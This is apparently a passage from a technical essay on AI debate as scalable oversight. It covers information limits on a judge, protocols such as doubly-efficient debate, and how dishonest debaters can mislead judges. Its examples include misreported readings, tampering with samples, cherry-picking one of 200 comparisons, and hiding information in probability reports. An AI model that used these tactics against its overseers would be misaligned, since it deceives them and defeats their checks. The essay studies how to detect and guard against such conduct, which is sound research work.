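For 1,048,576 states, she needs 20 measurements to be certain. With 10, her chance of being right is at most 1 in 1,024, no matter how much computation she uses.

Computation affects how well she uses her queries. If she asks about the states one at a time, she needs about half a million queries on average. To finish in 20, she has to halve the remaining states with every query, and finding a measurement that does this may take a lot of computation. A query to which "yes" has probability $p$ leaves, on average, $p^2+(1-p)^2$ of the probability on states not yet ruled out. This is never less than one half, although a lucky answer can eliminate more than half.

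### Two ciphers

A judge facing a hard question often can't tell whether she lacks time or information. Claude Shannon's theory of ciphers, published in 1949, contains a clear example of each.

Take a message in English that someone has encrypted with a key of 128 random bits. There are $26^n$, or about $2^{4.7n}$, strings of $n$ letters, but only about $2^{1.5n}$ of them read as English. If a wrong key turns the ciphertext into more or less random letters, they will read as English with a probability of about $2^{-3.2n}$. There are $2^{128}$ keys, so the expected number of wrong keys that give a readable message is roughly

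$$2^{\,128-3.2n}.$$

For 20 letters this is $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion false messages. At 40 letters it is about one, and at 60 letters it is $2^{-64}$. So once the message is somewhat longer than 40 letters, the ciphertext determines it, and anyone could find it by trying every key. At a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about $10^{19}$ years.

A one-time pad is a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. Suppose a laboratory reports the result of a drug trial as either WORKS or FAILS, and encrypts the word by moving each letter forward in the alphabet by the amount the key gives (A for 0, B for 1 and so on). The judge intercepts MXOLE. The key QJXBM decrypts this to WORKS, and the key HXGAM decrypts it to FAILS. A computer can try all 11,881,376 five-letter keys in seconds, but the results will contain every five-letter string exactly once.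 Since all the keys were equally likely, the judge knows no more about the drug than before.

So the search that takes seconds does not recover the message, although the one that takes $10^{19}$ years would. If the debaters know the pad and the judge has only the ciphertext, the cost function that Brown-Cohen and Irving assume cannot exist.

### Four kinds of fact

The facts a judge may lack fall into four classes.

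| Class | Examples | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Derivable by reasoning | The number of primes up to $x$; a long message under a 128-bit key | Computation, perhaps far more than anyone can afford |
| Found by search | The passport office's current waiting time; the result of a published trial | Reading a record that somebody has already made |
| Open to a new experiment | Whether an untested drug lowers blood pressure; the breed of a dog standing on grass | A measurement that nobody has made yet |
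| Lost | How a coin landed, if nobody looked before picking it up; a message whose every copy has burned along with its pad | Nothing |

Facts that can be found by searching are harder to classify. If the record is already in the judge's files, it is part of $X$, and the fact is derivable even if the files are enormous. If the record is on a website she has not opened, opening the page is an observation, because it adds something to $X$ that she could not have computed. It takes little effort only because somebody else has already done the experiment. Most of the facts people miss in everyday life can be looked up this way, which probably explains much of the appeal of treating ignorance as a matter of cost.

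A world-only fact is one that the judge's existing information doesn't determine, so only new observation can settle it. Which facts observation can settle changes over time. DNA sequencing has made it possible to establish the parentage of some people who died centuries ago, which once seemed impossible to recover. Other facts become impossible to settle. For example, nobody can now find out whether a patient who died last year would have responded to a different drug. A judge also can't recover the burned message, even if the basic laws of physics are reversible and the message survives in the motions of the smoke, because nobody could measure those motions.

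Facts about the future can be world-only even when the laws that govern them are known. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they doubled every day, halving the error in today's measurements would extend the forecast by one day, and making the measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about ten. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate. Better instruments can extend this limit a little, but no measurement is perfect, and uncertainty at the scale of atoms eventually grows large enough to matter. One has to wait to learn whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. How often it rains at that time of year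 may still be predictable, since Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often are.

### What computation does add

A mathematician who knows the axioms gains no information from a proof by Shannon's measure, because the axioms already imply the theorem. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, because people do learn from proofs. In his account, deduction can increase a statement's surface information but not its depth information. A reasoner may start with many possibilities that seem open and find only after long work that most of them are contradictory.

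Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what an observer is able to do with it. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of prediction methods that the observer can use, and define the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ as the smallest average error that any method in the family achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

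The usable information, $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$, is the amount by which access to $X$ lowers this error. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, it equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, usable information can violate the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. An observer who can only analyze ordinary language gets almost no usable information from the ciphertext but a good deal from the decrypted text, so decryption creates usable information.

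This is a real gain for a bounded judge, but it has a ceiling. Suppose her methods at least include stating the correct overall frequencies of $Y$. Her uncertainty without $X$ is then Shannon's $H(Y)$, and with any processed version $t(X)$ it can't be smaller than $H(Y\mid t(X))$, so

$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)\le I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Computation can raise usable information only up to the amount of information already in the data. That amount is large for a long message encrypted with a 128-bit key, but zero for one encrypted with a one-time pad. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information is zero for every family of methods when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

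Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask a related question about how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. Given a time limit $T$, they look for the program $P$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log 1/P(X)\big],$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure the observer can extract. The remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random. A secure pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into a million leaves the Shannon entropy at 128 bits. But Finzi and colleagues prove that such generators raise the time-bounded entropy by nearly the whole difference in length, while adding almost no epiplexity.

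Finzi and colleagues also tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models learned the pattern almost at once, and there was little structure or randomness to measure. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the output was in effect entirely random for them. Under rule 54 they kept improving as training continued and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are short and deterministic, so in Shannon's sense none of the final rows contains any information that was not in the first row.

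The other main example is AlphaZero, which starts from the short rules of a game and a short learning algorithm and ends up with megabytes of learned information and superhuman play. Everything it learns follows from those rules. It can discover that an opening is strong, but no amount of play against itself would reveal which opening a particular grandmaster has prepared for tomorrow.

### What Chalmers takes as given

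Finzi and colleagues remark that if a large enough computer could simulate the processes behind natural data, simulated data could in principle replace all of it. The simulation would still need a starting state. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that would be uncertain of nothing. It could calculate without limit, but it also had a starting state, because it knew the position of every object as well as every force in nature.

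The philosopher David Chalmers defends a modern relative of this idea, the scrutability thesis, in a 2012 book discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article *Constructing the World*. According to the thesis, there is a compact set of truths, with conjunction $D$, such that for every truth $S$ one can know a priori that if $D$, then $S$. A priori knowledge is knowledge whose justification does not depend on experience. "Can" here ignores practical limits, so even an infinitely long proof would count.

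This thesis supports the argument from cost less than it may seem to. It makes every truth derivable from a base that is compact only in the range of concepts it uses. Chalmers calls this base PQTI. P stands for the truths of fundamental physics, along with the size, shape and velocity of every large object and some truths about what would happen under other circumstances. Q covers what it is like to be each conscious being, I gives the reasoner's own place and time, and T states that nothing has been left out. Because quantum mechanics may leave the future open, P has to cover all of space and time, whereas Laplace needed only a single moment. P therefore includes the outcome of every experiment that anyone has run or will run.

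Chalmers illustrates the thesis with the Cosmoscope, an imaginary device that stores all this information and lets a user zoom in on any part of the world. A user could find out who Jack the Ripper was by looking at the streets of London in 1888. If the killer's identity has left no trace, it is a lost fact for anyone without a Cosmoscope, and better reasoning from the police files would not recover it.

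One step in Chalmers's argument helps to locate the boundary. He argues that someone who knows a claim $M$ on the strength of evidence $E$ can know "if $E$, then $M$" without relying on $E$. The review's example is Aurel, who has never been to Australia but knows from maps, pictures and other people's reports that Sydney has an opera house. Aurel could set this evidence aside and still work out that, if such evidence existed, Sydney would have an opera house. Critics may doubt whether anyone can suspend judgement about all of their evidence at once. Where the evidence can be set aside, though, reasoning can supply the conditional, but $E$ still has to come from the world.

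### Physics from a falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people greatly overestimate how much evidence a very strong reasoner needs. In the story, a humanity with an average IQ of 140 receives a message in flickering stars, at one bit a second. The first part is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about a month and a half to arrive. Researchers have ten years to study it before the next part comes, and after a few parts they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world.

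Yudkowsky then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and would be considering it as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the favoured one. He accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He thinks human science is nowhere near this limit.

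A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that three frames could not establish even Newton's law of gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each one billions of times harder. On video, they fall side by side and do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against attraction between masses. The downward acceleration could come from a planet far outside the frame, but it would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship or if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force. To separate such explanations, physicists built special equipment, such as the balance with 160-kilogram balls that Henry Cavendish shielded from draughts. titotal reveals near the end of the post that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics,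 made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

The two sides partly disagree about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would give general relativity a fairly high probability, which is more than writing down its equations among thousands of others, as a mathematician might do without any evidence. One commenter argued that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law for a mind fluent in the mathematics, so both would remain candidates until some observation separated them. The commenter thus supports the modest version of the claim but concedes titotal's main point, that the frames would not be enough to decide between the theories.

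Counting bits does not refute Yudkowsky on the laws of physics. Another commenter guessed that the basic laws would take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. A law also covers every apple, so evidence about it can turn up anywhere. But the bits in an image may not be relevant. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with the lens cap on produces a lot of data but almost no information. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to the apple passage, adds that a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

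In 2022 a group of forum users tried a small version of the story. The organiser posted an unexplained file of 2,095 numbers and gave participants two weeks to find the process that had produced them. They found it in two days. A short rule combined earlier numbers in the list to make later ones, beginning with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The participants inferred the rule, but they read the three starting numbers off the top of the file. The organiser thought the puzzle had been too easy, partly because the file recorded the complete run, whereas scientists usually have a few measurements from a much larger system. He added that a file from a cryptographic generator would have been nearly impossible to work out.

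Particular facts are more like the three starting numbers than the rule. Evolution could have taken many paths under the same laws of physics, so the shape of a receptor in the human heart depends on history, and somebody had to measure it. A strong enough reasoner might then be able to work out from existing measurements whether a new drug will bind to that receptor, but only testing its predictions can show how often this works. The drug's other effects in a particular patient depend on facts about that patient that cannot be derived from the laws of physics alone.

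### Experiments as oracles

The argument from cost treats an experiment as a slow subroutine. Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa, John Tucker and their collaborators have studied what a computer gains from such a subroutine if the time it takes also counts. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes their set-up, in which a Turing machine writes a query and pauses while a physical experiment runs. If the experiment finishes within a time limit that depends on the query's length, the machine resumes with the outcome, typically yes or no. Otherwise it resumes with a message that time ran out.

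Suppose the experiment compares an unknown weight with a test weight on a balance. The machine can find the binary digits of the unknown weight one by one by halving the range of possible weights each time. But the closer the two weights are, the more slowly the balance tips. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports that Beggs and his coauthors hold that measurement is similarly limited under any reasonable physical theory, with the time needed to reach the $n$-th digit growing at least exponentially with $n$. If the time doubles with every digit, a machine with time for $10^{18}$ steps can read about 60 digits, because $2^{60}$ is roughly $10^{18}$.

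Beggs and his coauthors prove that, for a broad class of experiments, a machine working in polynomial time can solve only problems in the class BPP//log\*. BPP contains the problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a small chance of error. The rest of the name refers to advice, a string that the algorithm is given without having to compute it and that is the same for all inputs of a given length. The advice may grow only as the logarithm of the input's length, so an input of a million symbols comes with some small multiple of 20 bits of advice. They conjecture that no device combining a computer with a physical experiment can do better in polynomial time. A larger class, P/poly, allows much longer advice, but the machine reaches it only if the link between computer and experiment does something that no computer could do.

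Even a short string of advice can contain information that no computation would have produced, since the digits of a physical quantity need not follow any computable pattern. The theorems are consistent with the data processing inequality on this point. The model assumes that the quantity has infinitely many exact digits and never drifts, whereas noise would limit a real balance's precision long before the sixtieth digit. The effort of measurement also grows exponentially only when the judge needs ever finer digits of one quantity. A judge who needs one fact about each of a thousand patients can make a thousand coarse measurements, and the total effort grows only in proportion to the number of measurements.

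## What debate can certify when the judge can query the world

A judge who needs one fact about each of a thousand patients would like to leave the measuring to the debaters and check as little of it as possible. Irving and colleagues illustrate the limit of this approach with a coin flip. Even if both debaters have seen how the coin landed, their debate can't settle the matter for a judge who never gets to look.

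### The coin that only the debaters see

Let Alice argue for heads and Bob for tails, so that exactly one of them is honest. Write $A$ for the way an honest Alice would argue if the coin had landed heads, and $B$ for the way an honest Bob would argue if it had landed tails. If the coin did land heads, Alice honestly plays $A$, and Bob can lie by playing $B$, as though it had landed tails. If it landed tails, Bob honestly plays $B$, and Alice can lie by playing $A$. Both worlds therefore produce the same transcript, or the same distribution of transcripts if the debaters randomise. Suppose the judge answers "heads" with probability $p$. She is right with probability $p$ in one world and $1-p$ in the other, and

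$$\min(p,\,1-p)\le \tfrac12 .$$

To certify how the coin landed, the judge would have to be right with probability above one half in both worlds. No debate lets her do that, regardless of how long it lasts, how fast she computes or how she rewards the debaters. Cross-examining separate copies of a debater doesn't help either, because a liar's copies can all tell the same false story.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) reach a related result through game theory in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They model competitive debate as cheap talk, a game in which messages don't directly affect the players' payoffs. Such a game has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer, so even a judge who reasons perfectly may gain nothing from the debate. This is a worst case, and they note that other teams' experiments have found competitive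 debates that do inform the judge. This may be because models are worse at arguing for falsehoods, but then the judge is relying on a tendency of the debaters that the rules of the debate don't guarantee.

### Evidence that nobody can forge

The proof assumes that a lying Bob can say and show everything that an honest Bob could. Uncovering the coin breaks this assumption, because Bob can't uncover tails when the coin landed heads.

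Irving and colleagues built a website for a game on this principle. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge sees only a blank rectangle. The debaters can say whatever they like about the picture, but each may reveal one pixel, and they can't fake its colour. If Alice says a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it covered effectively concedes the point. A single pixel can therefore support everything Alice says about colours. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once both debaters knew how the game worked.

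Evidence can help even when both sides have plenty of it. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite aims know all 40 cases. One can cite 32 and the other 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to check only four from each, which both can easily supply.

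One solution is to announce a random ranking of the possible submissions and favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked one. An economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while an economist with 8 can do so in only 70, so the one with more evidence wins about 99.8% of the time. An economist who cites a false case loses at once, but this threat is credible only because the politician can look the case up.

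Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the judge one experiment per debate. The world in their model consists of separate features. The debaters take turns stating the features' values, and the judge can test any one of them. Lying about a feature doesn't help a debater, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test that feature.

True statements about single features may still not be enough. If the answer depends on $N$ features and each debater has $N$ turns, either debater can reveal all of them, and the debate reaches the truth. With $N+1$ relevant features, the debate can fail completely. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of these features have the value 1, and the judge starts with no idea about any of them. As long as one feature is unrevealed, she thinks odd and even are equally likely.

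Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make broader claims as well. In the odd-or-even question, Alice could also state a running tally after each feature. If her final answer is false, at least one feature or tally she stated must be false too, and Bob only has to find one.

### Who can see the answers

What a debate can certify depends on who has access to the oracle.

| Who has access | The coin | What a debate can certify |
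|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody looked | What follows from the information the judge already has |
| The debaters only | Alice and Bob looked | The same, including claims such as "if these readings are right, the drug works", but not the readings themselves |
| The debaters and the judge | The judge can uncover it | The result of a long procedure that uses many oracle answers, even if the judge checks only one |

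When nobody has access to the answer, the best outcome is an admission of ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits not knowing and successfully argues that this is justified. Ignorance is easy to justify when the question is about a coin that nobody saw. But if the debaters may have looked, a debater who knows the answer can pretend not to, and the judge cannot tell the difference.

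### Why one prover is not enough

Without an oracle, the judge would need only one debater to decide any problem in PSPACE. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any such problem, if the verifier can ask random questions. This result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proof.

Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false,

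$$x\text{ and }y\;\to\;xy,\qquad x\text{ or }y\;\to\;1-(1-x)(1-y).$$

These formulas give the usual truth values at 0 and 1, and they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For $x=5$ and $y=7$, "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(-4)(-6)=-23$. The verifier uses these extra points to catch lies. Modulo a large prime $p$, two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at most at $d$ of the $p$ points. If the prover describes the wrong polynomial, a check at a random point exposes the error with probability at least $1-d/p$.

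Now suppose the formula contains an oracle answer $O(x)$, which is the reading from Monday's blood sample if $x=0$ and from Tuesday's if $x=1$. The verifier would need to know $O(5)$, and there is no such sample. One can define a value for it by drawing a straight line through the two readings, which gives

$$\tilde O(5)=-4\,O(0)+5\,O(1).$$

But no instrument returns this number, so someone has to take both readings and combine them. For 20-bit queries, the value at a typical extra point combines the answers to all 1,048,576 possible queries.

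Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle comes with an extension of this kind. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use the same idea for a database in *How to Avoid Debate*, and their verifier needs only one query. The owner of a complete database can calculate the extension from its entries, but experiments that nobody has run provide no entries to calculate it from.

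A cleverer proof for a single prover would not solve the problem in general. Complexity theorists showed in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails relative to a random oracle, whose answer to each query is fixed in advance by a coin toss. The argument about the hidden coin helps explain why. Suppose a million coins are covered, a prover truthfully claims that the number of heads is even, and an honest prover would convince the judge. If the judge uncovers at most 20 coins, there is some coin she uncovers with probability at most 20 in a million. If that coin is turned over, the claim becomes false, but a dishonest prover can repeat exactly what the honest one would have said before the flip, and the judge will notice only if she happens to uncover that coin.

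*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses the same device in a proof about privacy, where a cheating prover runs an internal copy of the honest prover and feeds it a false oracle. The judge of the million coins has a much easier task with two debaters, because an honest Bob who knows every coin can point to the one that Alice misreported.

Irving and colleagues' theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises, meaning it still holds when all parties get the same oracle. In the formula $\exists x\,\forall y\ldots\,H(q,x,y,\ldots)$, the debaters choose $x$ and $y$, and the judge runs $H$ on the statements they made. If $H$ needs an oracle answer, she makes an ordinary query that the oracle can answer, so nobody has to look inside the oracle or rewrite it as a polynomial. This matters a great deal for supervising AI, because we have no formula for a human judgement or a blood analyzer.

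Debate requires at least one honest debater, an assumption that Chen, Kalai and Xi find particularly worrying. If both debaters support the same false answer, nobody points out the misreported coin. They therefore return to a single prover and require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle answers change. A false output then requires many false oracle answers, which random checks can detect. Their most efficient protocol uses on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries.

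Guan and colleagues reduce the judge's other work by saving the AI's state and repeatedly restoring it, so the AI can't adjust an answer to the judge's other questions. In their test on robust computations with up to 67 million oracle calls, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries. These methods don't need an honest opponent, but they can't handle the million-coin case, where a single answer decides the result.

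### Checking one step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate keeps the honest opponent and can handle the million coins. All parties agree on a procedure $M$, an input $x$ and an oracle, which may be a world oracle. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. Alice claims that $M$ outputs "yes", and Bob denies it.

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of $M$ on $x$.
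2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step uses.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step, with a query of her own if the step is an oracle answer. Alice wins if her entry is right, and Bob wins if it is not.

If the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice writes the true transcript, and every step Bob could name passes. If the true answer is "no", a transcript ending in "yes" must contain a step that doesn't follow from the entries it uses. An honest Bob runs $M$ himself, finds such a step and names it. The judge is therefore always right when the honest side plays correctly, and she makes at most one query.

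Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for this setting. Theorem 5.3 covers the protocol above, which relies on cross-examination. The parties may question separate copies of a debater, and the judge may read selected parts of the transcript. Theorem 5.1 covers a protocol without cross-examination. It uses repeated halving, as in the debate about prime numbers, but at each midpoint Alice states what the computation's memory should contain. In the table, $T$ is the number of steps in the procedure, $S$ is the memory it uses and $l$ is the length of a query. The notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors.

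| | Theorem 5.1: repeated halving | Theorem 5.3: cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest debater's time | $O(T\log T)$ | $O(T\log T)$ |
| Judge's time | $O(S\log T)$ | $O(l\log T)$ |
| Judge's oracle queries | At most 1 | At most 1 |

The number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The judge's time grows very slowly, since going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles $\log T$.

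### A laboratory log

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 frozen blood samples from patients who took a new drug. The agreed procedure is to test each sample for an enzyme that signals liver damage, add 1 to a running count if the level is normal, and answer "yes" if the final count is at least 900. Only 896 samples have normal levels, so the right answer is "no". Alice, who wants a "yes", submits a log of every reading and every running count. She can cheat in several ways.

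| How Alice gets to "yes" | What Bob names | What the judge does | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| She records four high readings as normal | One of the four readings | She has that sample tested again | 1 |
| She copies every reading correctly but once adds 5 to the count | The row with the wrong sum | She redoes the sum | 0 |
| She reports a count of 896 and still answers "yes" | The last line | She compares 896 with 900 | 0 |

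Without Bob, the judge would have to test samples at random. If four readings are false, 100 tests give her about a one in three chance of finding at least one of them, and she needs more than 500 tests for a 95% chance. If Bob is honest and well informed, she needs only one test. If she can't read selected rows of a long log, she can narrow it to a single row in ten rounds of repeated halving.

Bob can do this only if he knows which readings are false. In the proofs, each honest debater runs the whole procedure, including all its oracle queries. Bob must therefore have tested all 1,000 blood samples himself or be able to predict the results accurately. If he knows only that the total is too high and picks a reading at random, he has a 1 in 250 chance of choosing one of the four false ones. The protocol reduces the judge's measurements from 1,000 to one, but the debaters still need to know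 or predict all 1,000 results.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems by assuming that these systems can simulate human judgement very accurately on any query. Predicting the result of a blood test for a patient nobody has examined may be even harder, and for some tests it may be impossible.

Li and colleagues consider a Bob who has to check the answers himself. If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support a claim and that a majority decides, a single bad paper overturns the result, so Bob has to examine all 50. Their protocol, like prover-estimator debate, rejects an argument this unstable, even if all 50 papers are sound. They prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better for such debaters. The same would apply to a log with exactly 900 normal samples. Bob can judge it easily if he already knows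 every reading, but otherwise he may have to test all 900.

The debaters also must not be able to tamper with the samples or the analyzer. If Alice controls the analyzer, or can swap the tubes before the second test, a false reading will pass the check as easily as a true one. The judge is then like someone who hears about the coin but never sees it. She needs to be able to get the answer without relying on either debater.

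### Twenty bits out of a million

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's effort by the number of bits she inspects, whether they come from the input or from the debate. The input can be a set of measurements that the debaters know and the judge can look up one by one. Alice computes the answer with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a faulty gate. If the circuit has $s$ gates, the judge needs at most

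$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits, because she reads the number of the gate that Bob names, Alice's value for it and the values of its two inputs.

A circuit of just under a million gates can determine whether a million readings, each 0 or 1, contain an odd number of 1s, so the judge inspects about 23 bits. Twenty of these specify where she looks, and at most two are readings from the world. The paper's rough figure for an input of a million is $\log_2 n$, or around 20 bits. Harder computations need somewhat more, and a circuit with a trillion gates would take 43 bits.

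The judge can't do much better than this, even if she chooses her queries partly at random. For a question whose answer can depend on any of $n$ readings, an error rate of at most one third requires at least $\log_2 n-3$ queries, or about 17 for a million readings. The proof applies the coin argument to each reading in turn, using two inputs that differ only in that reading but have different answers, and a single debate transcript that fits both. If the judge doesn't look at the reading, she gives the same answer to both inputs and is wrong about one of them. A judge who makes $q$ queries, choosing each based on the previous answers, could look at fewer than $2^q$ different readings across all possible answers. If $q$ is too small, there is no chance she will look at most of the million readings, and a liar can safely misreport any of those.

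### The right procedure

A verdict of "yes" on the blood samples certifies that the agreed procedure outputs "yes", but not that the drug is safe for the liver. Suppose the enzyme rises only months after the damage begins, and the laboratory froze the samples after two weeks. Alice can then submit an error-free log with 990 normal readings even though the drug damages the liver. Bob has no false step to point out, so the judge correctly rules for Alice.

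Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version that also lets a debater challenge the choice of procedure. Alice proposes a plan and justifies each part, and the agreed procedure begins by checking whether every part is clearly correct. Bob can then dispute the choice of enzyme, and people judge whether it is clearly correct. This helps if they know how slowly the enzyme rises. If they don't, they may approve the plan, and the debate certifies only that they would approve it. Somebody could settle the matter by comparing the enzyme with biopsies from the same patients. A debate could check the log of that comparison too, but the judge would first have to accept that biopsies show the damage she cares about.

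Even a sound procedure doesn't determine everything a debate conveys to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a version in which Alice reports probabilities and can alter them slightly without losing. She can use these alterations to convey information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An honest Alice can't do this in the deterministic protocol, because the procedure, the input and the oracle fix every entry in her transcript, but she regains some freedom if she may choose the procedure.

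In a social science example from Li and colleagues, an AI agent could abuse this freedom by computing hundreds of statistics for different parts of the population and then picking the most surprising one to analyze. With 200 comparisons and a 5% false alarm rate, about ten will look significant even if there is nothing to find. The agent can then submit a log of one comparison in which every reading and sum is correct. Bob can object to the omission of the other 199 only if the agreed procedure requires the agent to record every comparison.

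## Experiments that are noisy, unrepeatable or wrong

A judge who retests a disputed blood sample relies on the analyzer to give the same reading every time, but real instruments vary. Suppose a sample is so close to the limit that the analyzer reads "normal" only 70% of the time. If Alice records the "normal" reading she got and Bob challenges it, there is a 30% chance that the judge's test will read "high" and Alice will lose despite having been honest.

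Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend doubly-efficient debate to a stochastic oracle, whose answers are independent random draws. They consider this necessary for most real situations, whether the answers come from people or from nature. A single answer no longer proves a debater right or wrong, so the debaters argue about how probable that answer is.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a procedure approves a drug if none of 1,000 patients has a severe reaction, and each patient's true risk is 1 in 1,000. The chance of approval is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If Alice states a risk of zero for every patient, approval becomes certain, although each of her statements is off by only a thousandth. The judge would need about 3,000 tests of a single statement to have a 95% chance of seeing a reaction and so refuting it.

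Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by limiting how sensitive the procedure may be to its oracle. A procedure $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at an oracle $O$ if, for any other oracle $O'$,

$$\sup_x\big|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\big| < K\,\sup_z\big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|,$$

where sup stands for the largest value over all inputs $x$ or all queries $z$. If no answer's probability changes by more than $\delta$, the procedure's chance of saying "yes" changes by less than $K\delta$.

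For a procedure that tests one patient chosen at random and reports the result, $K$ is about 1. For the laboratory log, which needs 900 normal samples out of 1,000, $K$ depends on how close the number of normal samples is to 900. If exactly 900 are normal, a small error $\delta$ in every answer lowers the chance of "yes" by about $900\delta$, so $K$ is about 900. If 950 are normal, $K$ is about 14, because many readings would have to change to alter the result. In the worst case, $K$ grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$.

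### Debating probabilities

Alice claims that $M$ outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds, and Bob disputes this. The protocol sets a precision $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and builds the transcript one entry at a time.

1. Alice states a probability $\hat p_t$ that the next entry is 1, given the earlier entries that this step uses.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
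3. If the result is at most $\hat p_t$, the next entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob accepts the step or challenges it. If he challenges it, the judge puts the disputed query to the oracle $r=192d^2\log 100$ times. Bob wins if the share of 1s differs from $\hat p_t$ by at least $1/(4d)$, and Alice wins if it doesn't.

If Bob never challenges, the last entry is the verdict.

The debaters flip the coin together so that neither can choose how it lands. Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.7 that the entry is 1, then Bob's copy answers 0.55 and Alice's copy answers 0.80. The two answers add up to 1.35. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.35, which is below 0.7, so the entry is 1. If either answer is truly random, the result is too, whatever the other debater picked. Without this step, Alice could state an accurate probability and then choose the outcome that suited her.

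An honest debater estimates each probability from many samples, which in practice means predicting what the oracle would answer. Honest Bob challenges when Alice's figure differs from his own by at least $1/(2d)$. If Bob doesn't challenge, the judge measures nothing, and every "reading" in the transcript is a random draw from a probability Alice stated. The transcript is therefore a simulated run of the experiment and contains no actual sample results.

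Let $M$ be a $K$-Lipschitz procedure that takes $T$ steps, makes queries of length $l$, and gives the right answer with probability above two thirds. By Theorem 6.2, the debate then has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. When the true answer is "yes", honest Alice gets a "yes" from the judge with probability at least 60%, whatever Bob does. When it is "no", honest Bob keeps that probability to at most 40%. Each honest debater needs time $O(K^2T\log T)$, while the judge needs time $O(K^2+l\log T)$ and makes $O(K^2)$ queries.

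In the "no" case, the proof bounds the chance of error at 2/5. The procedure wrongly outputs "yes" up to a third of the time, misstatements too small for Bob to catch add at most 1/150, and allowances for unlucky samples add 1/25 and 1/50. Repeating the debate reduces the error, but a majority vote needs about 130 debates to be right 99% of the time.

### Twenty million measurements

The number of queries the judge makes does not depend on $T$, but it is very large even for the least sensitive procedures.

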